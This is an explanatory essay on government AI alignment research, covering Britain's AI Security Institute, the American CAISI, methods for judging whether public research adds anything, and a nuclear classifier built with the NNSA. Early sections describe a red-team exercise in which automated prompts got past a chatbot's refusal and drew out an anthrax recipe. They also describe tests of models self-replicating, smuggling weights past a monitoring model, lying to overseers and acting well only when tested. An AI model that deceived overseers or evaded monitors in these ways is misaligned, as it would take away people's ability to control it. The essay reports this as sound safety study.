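# Alignment research that only states are positioned to do

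## How governments came to do alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. The problem exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They expose a system to very large amounts of data and reward the outputs they like, but they only partly understand how the resulting system works. A system that behaves well in training may have learned what its trainers wanted, or something else that looks the same under training conditions. Companies, universities and charities did most of the early work on this problem. Governments have joined them since 2023, with the United Kingdom making the largest effort.

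### Alignment research and evaluation

Governments came to alignment research through evaluation, a related activity that means measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do, without necessarily changing how anyone builds it. For example, researchers can evaluate whether a model deceives its overseers by setting up a task in which lying would help it, such as one where it has made a mistake and could hide it. They then count how often the model lies. If they go on to change the training so that the model tells the truth even when lying would help it, they are doing the part of alignment research that evaluation cannot supply.

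Alignment research and evaluation overlap. Researchers can't tell whether new training worked without running the test again, so they need evaluations and build many of their own. But much evaluation has little to do with alignment. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes four experts in a government building in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The exercise measured how well a model's safeguards hold up against a malicious user, so a model that did exactly what every user asked would fail it.

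The experts worked for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute for its first fifteen months. On its website, AISI frames alignment as two questions: "How reliably do AI systems behave as intended, and how can we improve this?" It lists "control" as a separate area, in which researchers assume that alignment may have partly failed and ask what monitoring and restrictions would still stop the system from doing damage.

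Four kinds of organisation do alignment research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own safety teams, the best known being those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These teams can test new training methods directly on the strongest systems, which few others can do. University researchers mostly work on smaller models or study companies' released models from the outside. Nonprofits, such as the Alignment Research Center in California, rely largely on donations and can study theoretical questions without having a product in mind. Governments joined most recently, usually by setting up an AI safety institute, a public body with technical staff that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of these institutes have no regulatory power. Besides Britain and the United States, The Indian Express lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan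 and Singapore as countries that have formed one.

### From testing to alignment at AISI

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Indian Express, Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He later explained his reasons by saying that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

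The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, made the case in more detail. It argued that developers might do their own safety research, but no common standard governed its quality or consistency. It also argued that only governments could run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require "very sensitive knowledge" that no one else holds. Both arguments are about evaluation. The document also mentioned "supporting research", but it gave no comparable reason why a government should work out how to build AI systems that behave as intended.

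In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" in the institute's name would become "Security". The announcement suggested that the institute was moving further away from alignment. The press release, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks to study. It also announces a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. All of the listed risks start with a person who wants to do harm. Yet Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and his letter to Parliament the same year, *Letter AI Security Institute*, cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that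 risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Alignment research addresses the risks from the models themselves, and the institute's staff went on to work on these despite the new name.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* helps explain how a testing body comes to do alignment research. Its Autonomous Systems team studies whether AI systems could escape human control. The team breaks a dangerous ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the smaller abilities it would require, then builds a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks. The team wrote 50 such tasks for self-replication. In one test, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while completing a legitimate job, without another language model noticing.

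All of this work measures whether a model *can* do something. The same team also studies whether models are inclined to take severely misaligned actions, such as trying to permanently evade human control. If a capability test gives a bad result, a government can respond by putting up barriers. A bad result on inclination is harder to act on, because barriers may not hold against a system that works to get past them. The better answer would be a system without the inclination, but testing can't produce one.

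In May 2025 AISI's alignment team published its own agenda, which starts from that gap. Its first concern is honesty, which means training a system to answer truthfully even when its human overseers can't check the answers. Its second is theoretical guarantees, which are mathematical arguments that a training method will lead to honest behaviour if certain assumptions hold. Tests cover a finite number of situations, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then (The Indian Express lists this among the things AISI studies). A proof would cover every situation that meets its assumptions, but the approach depends on whether real neural networks meet them, which is uncertain.

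The agenda also relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team drafts a safety case for a future system, looks for the steps that nobody can yet support, and turns them into problems for outside specialists, including mathematicians and computer scientists who have never worked on AI safety. Part of AISI's alignment effort therefore consists of grants. The institute says its grant funding across all its fields totals more than £15 million.

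### What the British institute has to work with

Two widely circulated figures about AISI need care. The Indian Express gives it "roughly 100 employees", but AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the total is probably much higher. The newspaper also reports £360 million in government funding, without naming a period. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, so the £360 million cannot be an annual budget. It would last almost five and a half years at that rate, and the institute was two and a half years old when the report came out, so the figure presumably includes money promised for future years.

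Neither sum shows how much Britain spends on alignment. The £66 million also funds work on cyber misuse, safeguards, the influence of AI on people's opinions and several other subjects, and AISI's description of its funding gives no breakdown by subject. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. This is a large advantage over most universities, though frontier developers still spend many times more than the institute does.

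Despite its prominence, AISI is only a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has no regulatory power, as The Indian Express notes. It tests models before release because companies let it, and they can decline. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a licensing regime for advanced AI, wrote in a 2025 brief that the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The brief is weak evidence because it is an advocate's summary of a ministerial promise, and more than a year later the institute still described itself as a research organisation inside a department.

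Accounts differ on how much companies tell AISI. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Indian Express reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps companies describe their general methods but not how they trained particular models. The difference matters a lot for alignment research, because a researcher who wants to change how training shapes a model's behaviour has to know how that model was trained.

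### The American counterpart

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that deals with measurement and technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording follows a late-September executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The order does not change the legal definition. Most writing about the body uses the name CAISI.

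CAISI gets about $10 million a year. The Indian Express reported that sum in May 2026 for the current year, and an Associated Press report in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gave it as the annual allocation, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio is about right, since the British institute's £66 million comes to $88 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express used. Comparing CAISI's $10 million with the £360 million, as people sometimes do, sets one year's funding against several years' and makes the gap look about five times wider than it is.

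The American body assesses advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its dealings with companies go back to voluntary commitments under Biden.

According to ABC News, the Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director. The center stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings. Others expect that being closer to the president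 will bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Alignment research takes years, and a center that changes leaders every few months is in no position to start it. In 2026, people who talk about government alignment research mostly mean the British government's work.

### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The institute published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it aloud to a House of Commons committee, and an MP who was present posted the transcript online in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the opening of their argument, which the transcript includes, the directors write that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence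 this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They add that this prospect has come a lot closer in recent months.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the directors' view that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations". The directors knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. They concluded, again with heavy hedging, that on the current course AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

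This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and it comes from an institute whose case for funding grows stronger as the problem looks worse. The judgement still deserves weight because AISI's staff have tested many of the leading models before release, and because the directors said only that nobody has shown the techniques will hold, not that they will fail. At least one developer was acting as if it shared the worry. WSOC-TV (2026) reported that, on the day of publication, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

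Burnham's response gave alignment a new place in British policy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement that he wants the G20 countries to reach in 2027. The first, which covers both alignment and evaluation, begins "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong". The statement also gives AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards, and mentions another £500 million from the Budget. The money is for testing frontier AI, but also for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the statement doesn't specify how the government will divide it.

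If the directors are right, somebody has to find better techniques fairly soon, but it need not be a government. The founding document of 2023 gave a reason for a government to run tests that draw on state secrets. The closest equivalent for alignment is a phrase in AISI's research agenda, where the institute says it favours solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". Honesty training and mathematical guarantees don't obviously fit that description, since a company or a university department could work on both, and some do. This leaves open which alignment research needs a state.

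## How to test whether government research adds anything

Officials face a similar question whenever they propose to spend public money. If a city pays a developer to build 50 flats, and the developer would have built 20 of them anyway, the spending added 30. Economists call the part of a result that exists only because of public spending its additionality. Governments have methods for estimating it, mostly for housing, jobs and business support, and these can be adapted to alignment research.

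### Additionality in public spending

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they plan significant spending. Officials first describe "business as usual", which is what they expect to happen if current arrangements continue without the proposal. This is the counterfactual with which they compare the proposal. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are called deadweight, and outcomes that the intervention causes are called additional.

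When officials describe business as usual, HM Treasury asks them to consider how people and organisations would pursue their own goals without the new policy. For alignment research, this rules out comparing a government project with the state of the field on the day the project starts, because companies and universities will keep working and one of them may reach the same result a year later without help. HM Treasury also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look better than it is.

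Evaluators need to subtract displacement, leakage and substitution as well as deadweight. Displacement is the loss elsewhere that offsets a gain, as when a subsidy in one town draws businesses from the next. Leakage is the benefit that goes to people outside the area or group the policy aims to help. Substitution happens when a firm swaps one activity for a similar one to collect public money, for example by hiring a jobless person and letting another employee go.

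The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) combines all of these in one formula. The government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency guide as out of date, but the Green Book still uses the same concepts. The guide's symbol for the net additional impact is AI, so N replaces it here to avoid confusion:

N = [G × (1 − L) × (1 − D) × (1 − S) × M] − [G₀ × (1 − L₀) × (1 − D₀) × (1 − S₀) × M₀]

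G is the gross impact, or everything the project produces. L, D and S are the shares that officials deduct for leakage, displacement and substitution. M is a multiplier for knock-on effects, such as builders spending their wages in local shops. The letters with a zero are the same quantities under business as usual, so the second bracket is the deadweight.

In one of the agency's own examples, a public scheme refurbishes 100 empty homes. People from outside the target community move into 20 of them, which leaves 80. A local housing provider that would have built 50 new houses now builds only 10, and subtracting the 40 displaced homes leaves 40. Owners would have refurbished 10 of the 100 homes anyway, and 8 of those would have gone to the target community. Subtracting these 8 leaves 32 homes added by the policy, though a minister could truthfully announce that it had refurbished 100.

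### What the terms mean for research

Research results are hard to count, so scholars of research policy, including Luke Georghiou of the University of Manchester and his co-authors, distinguish between input, output and behavioural additionality. Input additionality means that a grant makes the recipient spend more on research in total, rather than replacing money the recipient would have spent anyway. Output additionality means that the support leads to results, such as papers, patents or methods, that would not otherwise exist. Behavioural additionality means that the recipient goes about research differently because of the support, perhaps by working with new partners or taking on longer-term problems.

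Suppose the British institute gives a grant to a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety, to try to prove that a training method leads to honest behaviour. The grant has input additionality if her university would not have paid for the work itself. It has output additionality if she proves something that nobody else would have proved. It has behavioural additionality if she then stays in the field and brings two doctoral students with her, which could easily matter more than the proof. Behavioural additionality is also the easiest of the three to claim without evidence, because it takes years to show.

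Testing can change companies' behaviour too. The AI Security Institute describes itself as an independent technical partner to the companies and tells them about weaknesses it finds in their safeguards. If a company's own staff would have found a weakness the following week, nearly all of the benefit of fixing it would have come without the Institute.

A government alignment team displaces other work when it takes researchers or computing power from useful projects. Substitution would occur if a company cut its own safety testing because a public institute was doing it for free. The opposite may also happen, since public research sometimes leads companies to do more of their own, which economists call crowding in.

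Leakage is the term that fits alignment research worst. HM Treasury counts benefits to UK residents, and most people who would gain from a more honest American chatbot live elsewhere. But people in Britain use the same chatbots, and an AI system that escaped human control would probably affect more than one country. It makes more sense to count the benefits to everyone and set leakage at zero, although a Treasury official might fairly ask why British taxpayers should pay for all of the research.

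### What a few months are worth

Someone else would eventually reach most research results, so in those cases the government team's contribution is that the world gets the result sooner. The Homes and Communities Agency counts this as a form of additionality. Where the differences in timing are large, it suggests discounting, which treats a benefit as worth less the later it arrives. The effect is usually small. At a discount rate of 3 or 4 per cent a year, getting a fixed benefit six months earlier raises its value by less than 2 per cent.

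Alignment research needs a different calculation. Suppose a government team makes a method available at time t₁, and somebody else would have done so at a later time t₀. If the method gives a steady benefit b in each month of use, then:

value of acceleration = b × (t₀ − t₁)

Any benefit from the method after t₀ is deadweight, however important the method is. If a team invents a very valuable technique three weeks before a company would have, the team has added three weeks of the technique's use.

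This formula suits a method that makes today's models somewhat more reliable. But many alignment researchers worry about something else, which is whether a technique will be ready before developers train some much more capable system that today's techniques can't handle. Let d be the date when that happens, which nobody knows in advance, and let B be the value of having the technique by then. If the technique is worthless after d, then:

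value of acceleration = B × P(t₁ ≤ d < t₀)

P is the probability that the deadline falls between the two dates, which is the only case where the government's work makes a difference. If the deadline comes after both dates, the other group would have been in time anyway. If it comes before both, the government team is also too late.

A research lead of a few months can matter more in a fast-moving field. As an invented example, if a government team is six months ahead and finishes before the deadline, its lead makes a difference if the deadline falls within those six months. In a slow-moving field, the chance of the deadline arriving might be 0.2 per cent each month, or about 1.2 per cent over the six months. If the monthly chance is 3 per cent, the six-month chance is about 17 per cent, so the same lead is about 14 times as likely to make a difference.

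Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for AI, but Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, which suggests that at least one developer thinks weeks can matter.

But speed also works against the government. If AI tools help company researchers find alignment techniques sooner, t₀ moves closer to t₁. Each month of lead becomes more valuable, but the government team will probably have fewer of them. Anyone who cites the speed of AI as a reason for government research has to show that the lead won't shrink faster than the value of each month grows.

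### A worked example with ten researchers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government hires ten alignment researchers. One unit of work is what one researcher produces in a year, so the team's gross output is ten units a year.

HM Treasury tells officials to assume that whoever takes a new job leaves another one, a rule it calls the full displacement of jobs. How much hiring these ten people adds to alignment research therefore depends on what they would otherwise have done. If a researcher would have written software for a bank, alignment research loses nothing when she joins. But a company's alignment research shrinks if she would have done similar work there. The second case is realistic, because the AI Security Institute says it has hired technical experts from leading companies and academic laboratories.

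Suppose four of the ten would have done similar work at a company. They might have achieved more there, because they would have had more computing power and could have worked directly on the strongest models. But the company may replace them with equally good people who are new to alignment. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions.

| Invented case | Units lost at the company | Net gain from the team |
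|---|---|---|
| Four would have worked at the company, equally productively, and it doesn't replace them | 4 | 6 |
| The same four would each have done 1.5 times as much there | 6 | 4 |
| As in the row above, but the company replaces two of the four | 3 | 7 |
| All ten would have worked there at 1.5 times the output, and it replaces nobody | 15 | −5 |

The team does the same work in all four cases, but in the last one the government's spending reduces the total amount of alignment research.

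The formula from the housing guide gives the same answers. In the case with a net gain of four units, G is 10 and D is 0.6, with no leakage, substitution or multiplier and nothing in the second bracket. You could instead put the six units in the second bracket, as work that would have happened anyway, but doing both would subtract them twice. This mistake is easy to make when a researcher moves from a company to the government, because the move can be counted as both displacement and deadweight.

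Counting units of work doesn't measure their value. Suppose the team develops a reliable test for dishonesty in 18 months, six months sooner than a company would have. But the company project that lost the four researchers finishes two months late. If a month of either result is equally valuable, the net gain is four months. If a month of the company's result is worth three times as much, the delay cancels the gain.

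HM Treasury calls a figure like this factor of three a switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. Switching values are useful when nobody knows the true number. An official may not know how much more valuable the company's project is, but she may be fairly confident that it is less than three times as valuable.

### What "only states" can mean

Government research is additional if it would not have happened without the government. Saying that only states are positioned to do the research is a stronger claim, because it means that nobody else could have done it. People use "positioned" in a legal sense, a practical sense, or a sense that concerns motive.

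In the legal sense, only states can do the research because the law bars everyone else from doing it. American law, for example, treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. A university can't get round this by raising more money or hiring better people. But the state can let other people in, for instance by giving security clearances to a company's employees. So a legal bar means the state has to take part, but the work doesn't necessarily have to be done by the state's own researchers.

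In the practical sense, only states are positioned to do research when others are allowed to do it but can't. A company might let a government institute test an unreleased model and turn down every university that asks. While it lasts, this can exclude others as effectively as a legal bar, but the company could invite a nonprofit in next month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) already describes growing competition for the British institute from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Similarly, most universities can't match the public computing facilities that the institute can use, but a rich donor could pay for something comparable.

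The claim about motive is the weakest. It holds that others could do the research but have no reason to, usually because they couldn't make money from it. This may explain why companies stay away, but charities don't need to make money, as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work shows. One large donor could fund the missing research in a single round of grants, and states would then no longer be the only ones with a reason to do it. HM Treasury anticipates this when it asks officials to explain why businesses, households *and charities* can't achieve the outcome themselves.

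Donors have limited money and change their minds, which a defender of government research could cite in its favor. But governments change their minds too, as the American center's rapid turnover of directors shows. A gap that nobody is filling can still be a good reason to spend public money, even though a state isn't the only one that could fill it.

Research that only a state can do also differs from research that only a particular state can do. The British institute depends on mostly American companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount from a Politico report, the White House asked the leading developers to hold back new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, during which Britain could not test the newest models before release, even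 though another state could.

The same distinction matters when several governments can do the work. If the American center would have run a test a month later, the British institute has only produced the result a month sooner, even if no company or university could have run the test. Britain might still add something that the United States can't. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. A Chinese developer might accept a British finding more readily than an American one, although Britain's close alliance with the United States limits how neutral it can appear.

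### How public research bodies choose their work

Some public research bodies already ask questions like these when choosing what to work on, but none of the three considered here publishes a full test of whether its research adds to what others would do anyway.

The AI Security Institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also prefers solutions "best delivered" by a government-backed organisation. This preference comes closest to testing what a state adds, but it is much weaker than requiring that only a state could do the work. A government could be the best place for a project even if a company could do it nearly as well and was about to start.

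The institute's agenda doesn't explain how staff decide what a government delivers best, but its account of how the research should have an effect offers some clues. The institute wants to inform decision-makers in Britain and allied governments, turn its findings into international standards, and work with developers as an independent partner. It also cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which most outside researchers would struggle to do. These are plausible advantages for evaluation, but less obviously for proving a theorem about honesty. The institute says it can't publish all of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can only partly check its choices.

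The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, comes closer to additionality. According to ARIA's *How we work*, a field must be highly consequential for society, "under-explored relative to its potential impact", and ready for new people, ideas or resources to make a difference. A crowded field would fail the second condition, however important it was. Elsewhere ARIA describes its research as too speculative, too hard or too interdisciplinary "to pursue elsewhere", which is a direct claim that others would not do it.

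ARIA's condition that few people are exploring a field describes the present, but additionality depends on what would happen later without the funding. A field that few people are exploring today may be crowded in two years, and alignment could well be such a field. ARIA also applies its conditions to whole fields. For individual projects, reviewers score each proposal against the criteria in the call for applications (ARIA, 2024), so whether they consider who else would do the project depends on the call.

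The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) assesses every proposed programme with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. DARPA first asks what the researchers are trying to do, with no jargon. It then asks how people do it today and what limits current practice has, what is new in the approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and which tests along the way and at the end will show success.

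None of DARPA's eight questions is about who else would do the work. A proposal to train models to admit their mistakes could do well on all eight even if three companies were about to start the same project. Perhaps this omission matters less for DARPA, whose programmes are meant to be so risky that few others would attempt them. But some of the richest companies in the world are working on alignment, so it matters more there.

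Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to concentrate on work where it adds unique value, and they give becoming a research funder as an example of what it should avoid. But the institute already makes grants, including for alignment. Their objection has force, because money is probably the easiest thing for someone else to supply. The grants could still add something if the institute's staff, who see unreleased models that other funders usually don't, know better than those funders which problems matter.

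### What can serve as evidence

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a government project. Companies rarely publish their research plans, so outsiders can't tell whether one of them was about to start the same work, or had finished it and kept the result private. Once a government team announces a result, other groups also have a reason to abandon their own attempts, so the absence of a second result is weak evidence that none was coming.

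The people who know most about a project also have an interest in making it look good. HM Treasury tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the well-documented tendency to expect larger benefits, lower costs and faster delivery than a project achieves. A team is likely to overestimate its own additionality too.

The Homes and Communities Agency ranks an investigation of the particular case, such as a survey, as the best evidence officials can use, followed by figures from evaluations of similar projects, adjusted for the differences. Standard values from a guide rank last and are adequate only if officials explain why they fit. Government alignment research is too new to have many evaluations or any standard values, so somebody has to investigate each case.

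One simple test would be to ask a team's members which job offers they turned down. This is better than asking what they think they would have done, because an offer usually leaves a written record. The answers would show how many of the ten researchers in the earlier example had the option of doing similar work at a company.

Near-simultaneous results are some of the best evidence of how far ahead a government team was. If an independent group publishes the same finding three weeks after the government team, the lead was probably about three weeks. In cryptography, for example, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way in 1973 for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ was about four years ahead,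 but the public gained nothing from this because the agency kept the discovery secret until 1997. Anyone looking only at published papers would have concluded that the government had contributed nothing.

Refused requests for access are evidence of what other researchers can do in practice. If several universities asked a company for its training records and the company refused them all, a government team that obtained the records had something others could not get. But it matters who asked and when, since one refusal may reflect a busy month or a poor proposal. The British institute lost access to new models for 17 days, and a record of which projects stopped and which continued during that time could show how much of its research depends on that access.

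Legal barriers are the easiest to verify, because anyone can read the law, but they are also easy to overrate. A law may prevent everyone but the government from using a secret, but the research may not need that secret, and others may be able to reach the same conclusion from public information.

### Four questions to ask of any project

These considerations reduce to four questions that one can ask of any government project in alignment research.

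1. Which state input did it need? The input might be a secret, a legal power or a relationship that only a government has. Money and talented researchers don't qualify, because companies and charities have them too. To check an answer, imagine the project without the input and ask whether it could still have gone ahead.
2. Who else could have done it? A good answer names particular organisations, including other governments, and considers whether each had the access, the staff and a reason to do the work.
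3. When would they have done it? A rough range of dates is enough, as long as one compares it with the date by which developers need the result.
4. What did it cost other work? The cost includes the researchers and computing power that the project took from elsewhere, and the time that company staff spent helping the government team instead of doing their own safety work.

A project can deserve public money even if researchers outside government could do it. Any good university could study how to train a model to admit its mistakes, but if none would otherwise start for three years, a government that pays for the study now gets the results three years sooner. A project that depends entirely on a state secret can still add very little if the developers who would have to act on the result never learn of it.

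## Research that needs classified knowledge

Governments have some knowledge that no company, university or charity can lawfully obtain without their permission. They know in detail how nuclear weapons work. Their intelligence services track who hostile states are attacking and what tools they use. Governments also know of flaws in widely used software that its makers haven't found, because government hackers look for such flaws and don't always report them. Alignment research that depends on any of these secrets can't go ahead unless a state takes part.

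The British AI Security Institute's work on cyberattacks suggests how classified knowledge enters research. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify seriously harmful attacks that AI could make possible. They then use more than 80 automated tests to check models for the skills each attack would need. A university could build the same kind of test, but it would have to guess from public reports which attacks hostile states are preparing. This work is evaluation, though, as are most public examples of classified knowledge being used in AI research.

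### Classification, clearances and Restricted Data

Most American secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. To read it, a person needs a work-related reason and a clearance at that level, which the government grants after investigating their background.

Restricted Data works differently because no official has to do anything to make it secret. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes such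 information secret from the moment it exists, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. The Department of Energy's rules in *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* therefore cover anyone who might generate such information as well as people who already have access to it.

Restricted Data is a category rather than a level, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. People who work with it usually need a Q clearance from the Department of Energy, which the reference site PolicyRisk equates with a Top Secret clearance. The department also controls some unclassified nuclear information that people can see without a clearance, which shows that the government can share nuclear knowledge in a less sensitive form.

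In 1979 the US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, had pieced the explanation together after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government's lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some misgivings. After other publications printed similar material, the government dropped the case and the article came out, so no higher court ruled on whether the government can suppress what people work out for themselves.

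### Why a company can't test nuclear knowledge alone

A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon can ask it about textbook physics and mark the answers itself. But textbooks leave out the most dangerous steps, so the company's staff don't know the right answers there and can't tell a working design from a convincing mistake. If they did work out the right answers, their marking sheet would be Restricted Data, which they couldn't keep on ordinary computers or show to colleagues without clearances.

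OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it released its o1 model in December 2024. It said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data when testing the model for nuclear risks, so it couldn't assess some steps of weapons development. It added that a fuller assessment would require the Department of Energy.

A company that continued this research alone would also take a legal risk. It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. A safety team has no such intent, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. Developers who have publicly warned that their models might help weapons makers would find it especially hard to claim ignorance.

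Zhang and Henderson think a developer would very probably be liable if its model assembled bomb-making instructions from public sources. They may be overstating this, since the only court case ended inconclusively, but few company lawyers would want to risk another. The risk is greatest for developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't filter what a model tells people once anyone can run a copy.

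### How secret knowledge became a classifier

The strongest example of AI safety work that needed a state secret is a safeguard Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the agency's staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, acting as attackers to try to get dangerous information out of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they ran the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

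After a year of testing, the two organisations began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones much as an email filter sorts out spam. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch that August. Anthropic describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The agency wrote a list of indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Its experts drew on what they had learned from the red teaming, and they kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic.
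2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that can identify worrying questions in real time.
3. They used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic refined it in response, and they repeated the cycle.

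The list solved the central problem because Anthropic could learn from it what to look for without learning why. A customs officer can learn which machine parts to stop without learning how to build the centrifuge that needs them. The artificial prompts solved another problem, since the agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic doesn't explain how it trained the classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether it adjusted a model's weights or gave an existing model the list as instructions.

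In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were just over 300 in total, about 80 were harmless. That is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 45 per cent chance of flagging none out of 80.

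Small error rates matter here because very few people who ask about nuclear physics are building a bomb. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that caught nine or ten of them with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations. A person or another program would then have to pick out the real attempts.

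Anthropic ran into this problem when it applied the classifier to a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier did catch Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude dangerous prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. Anthropic doesn't report catching a real weapons builder, but there may not have been any in the traffic.

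Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, raises a more basic objection in Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. She dismisses the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it has none for the classifier to block.

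A model can't recite documents it has never seen. But the government argued in the *Progressive* case that public facts can become dangerous when someone combines them well, and language models do combine facts. Three years before the case, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips had designed a bomb on paper from public sources. The answers that the agency's experts got from Claude during their year of testing would settle the matter, but Anthropic's account doesn't include them.

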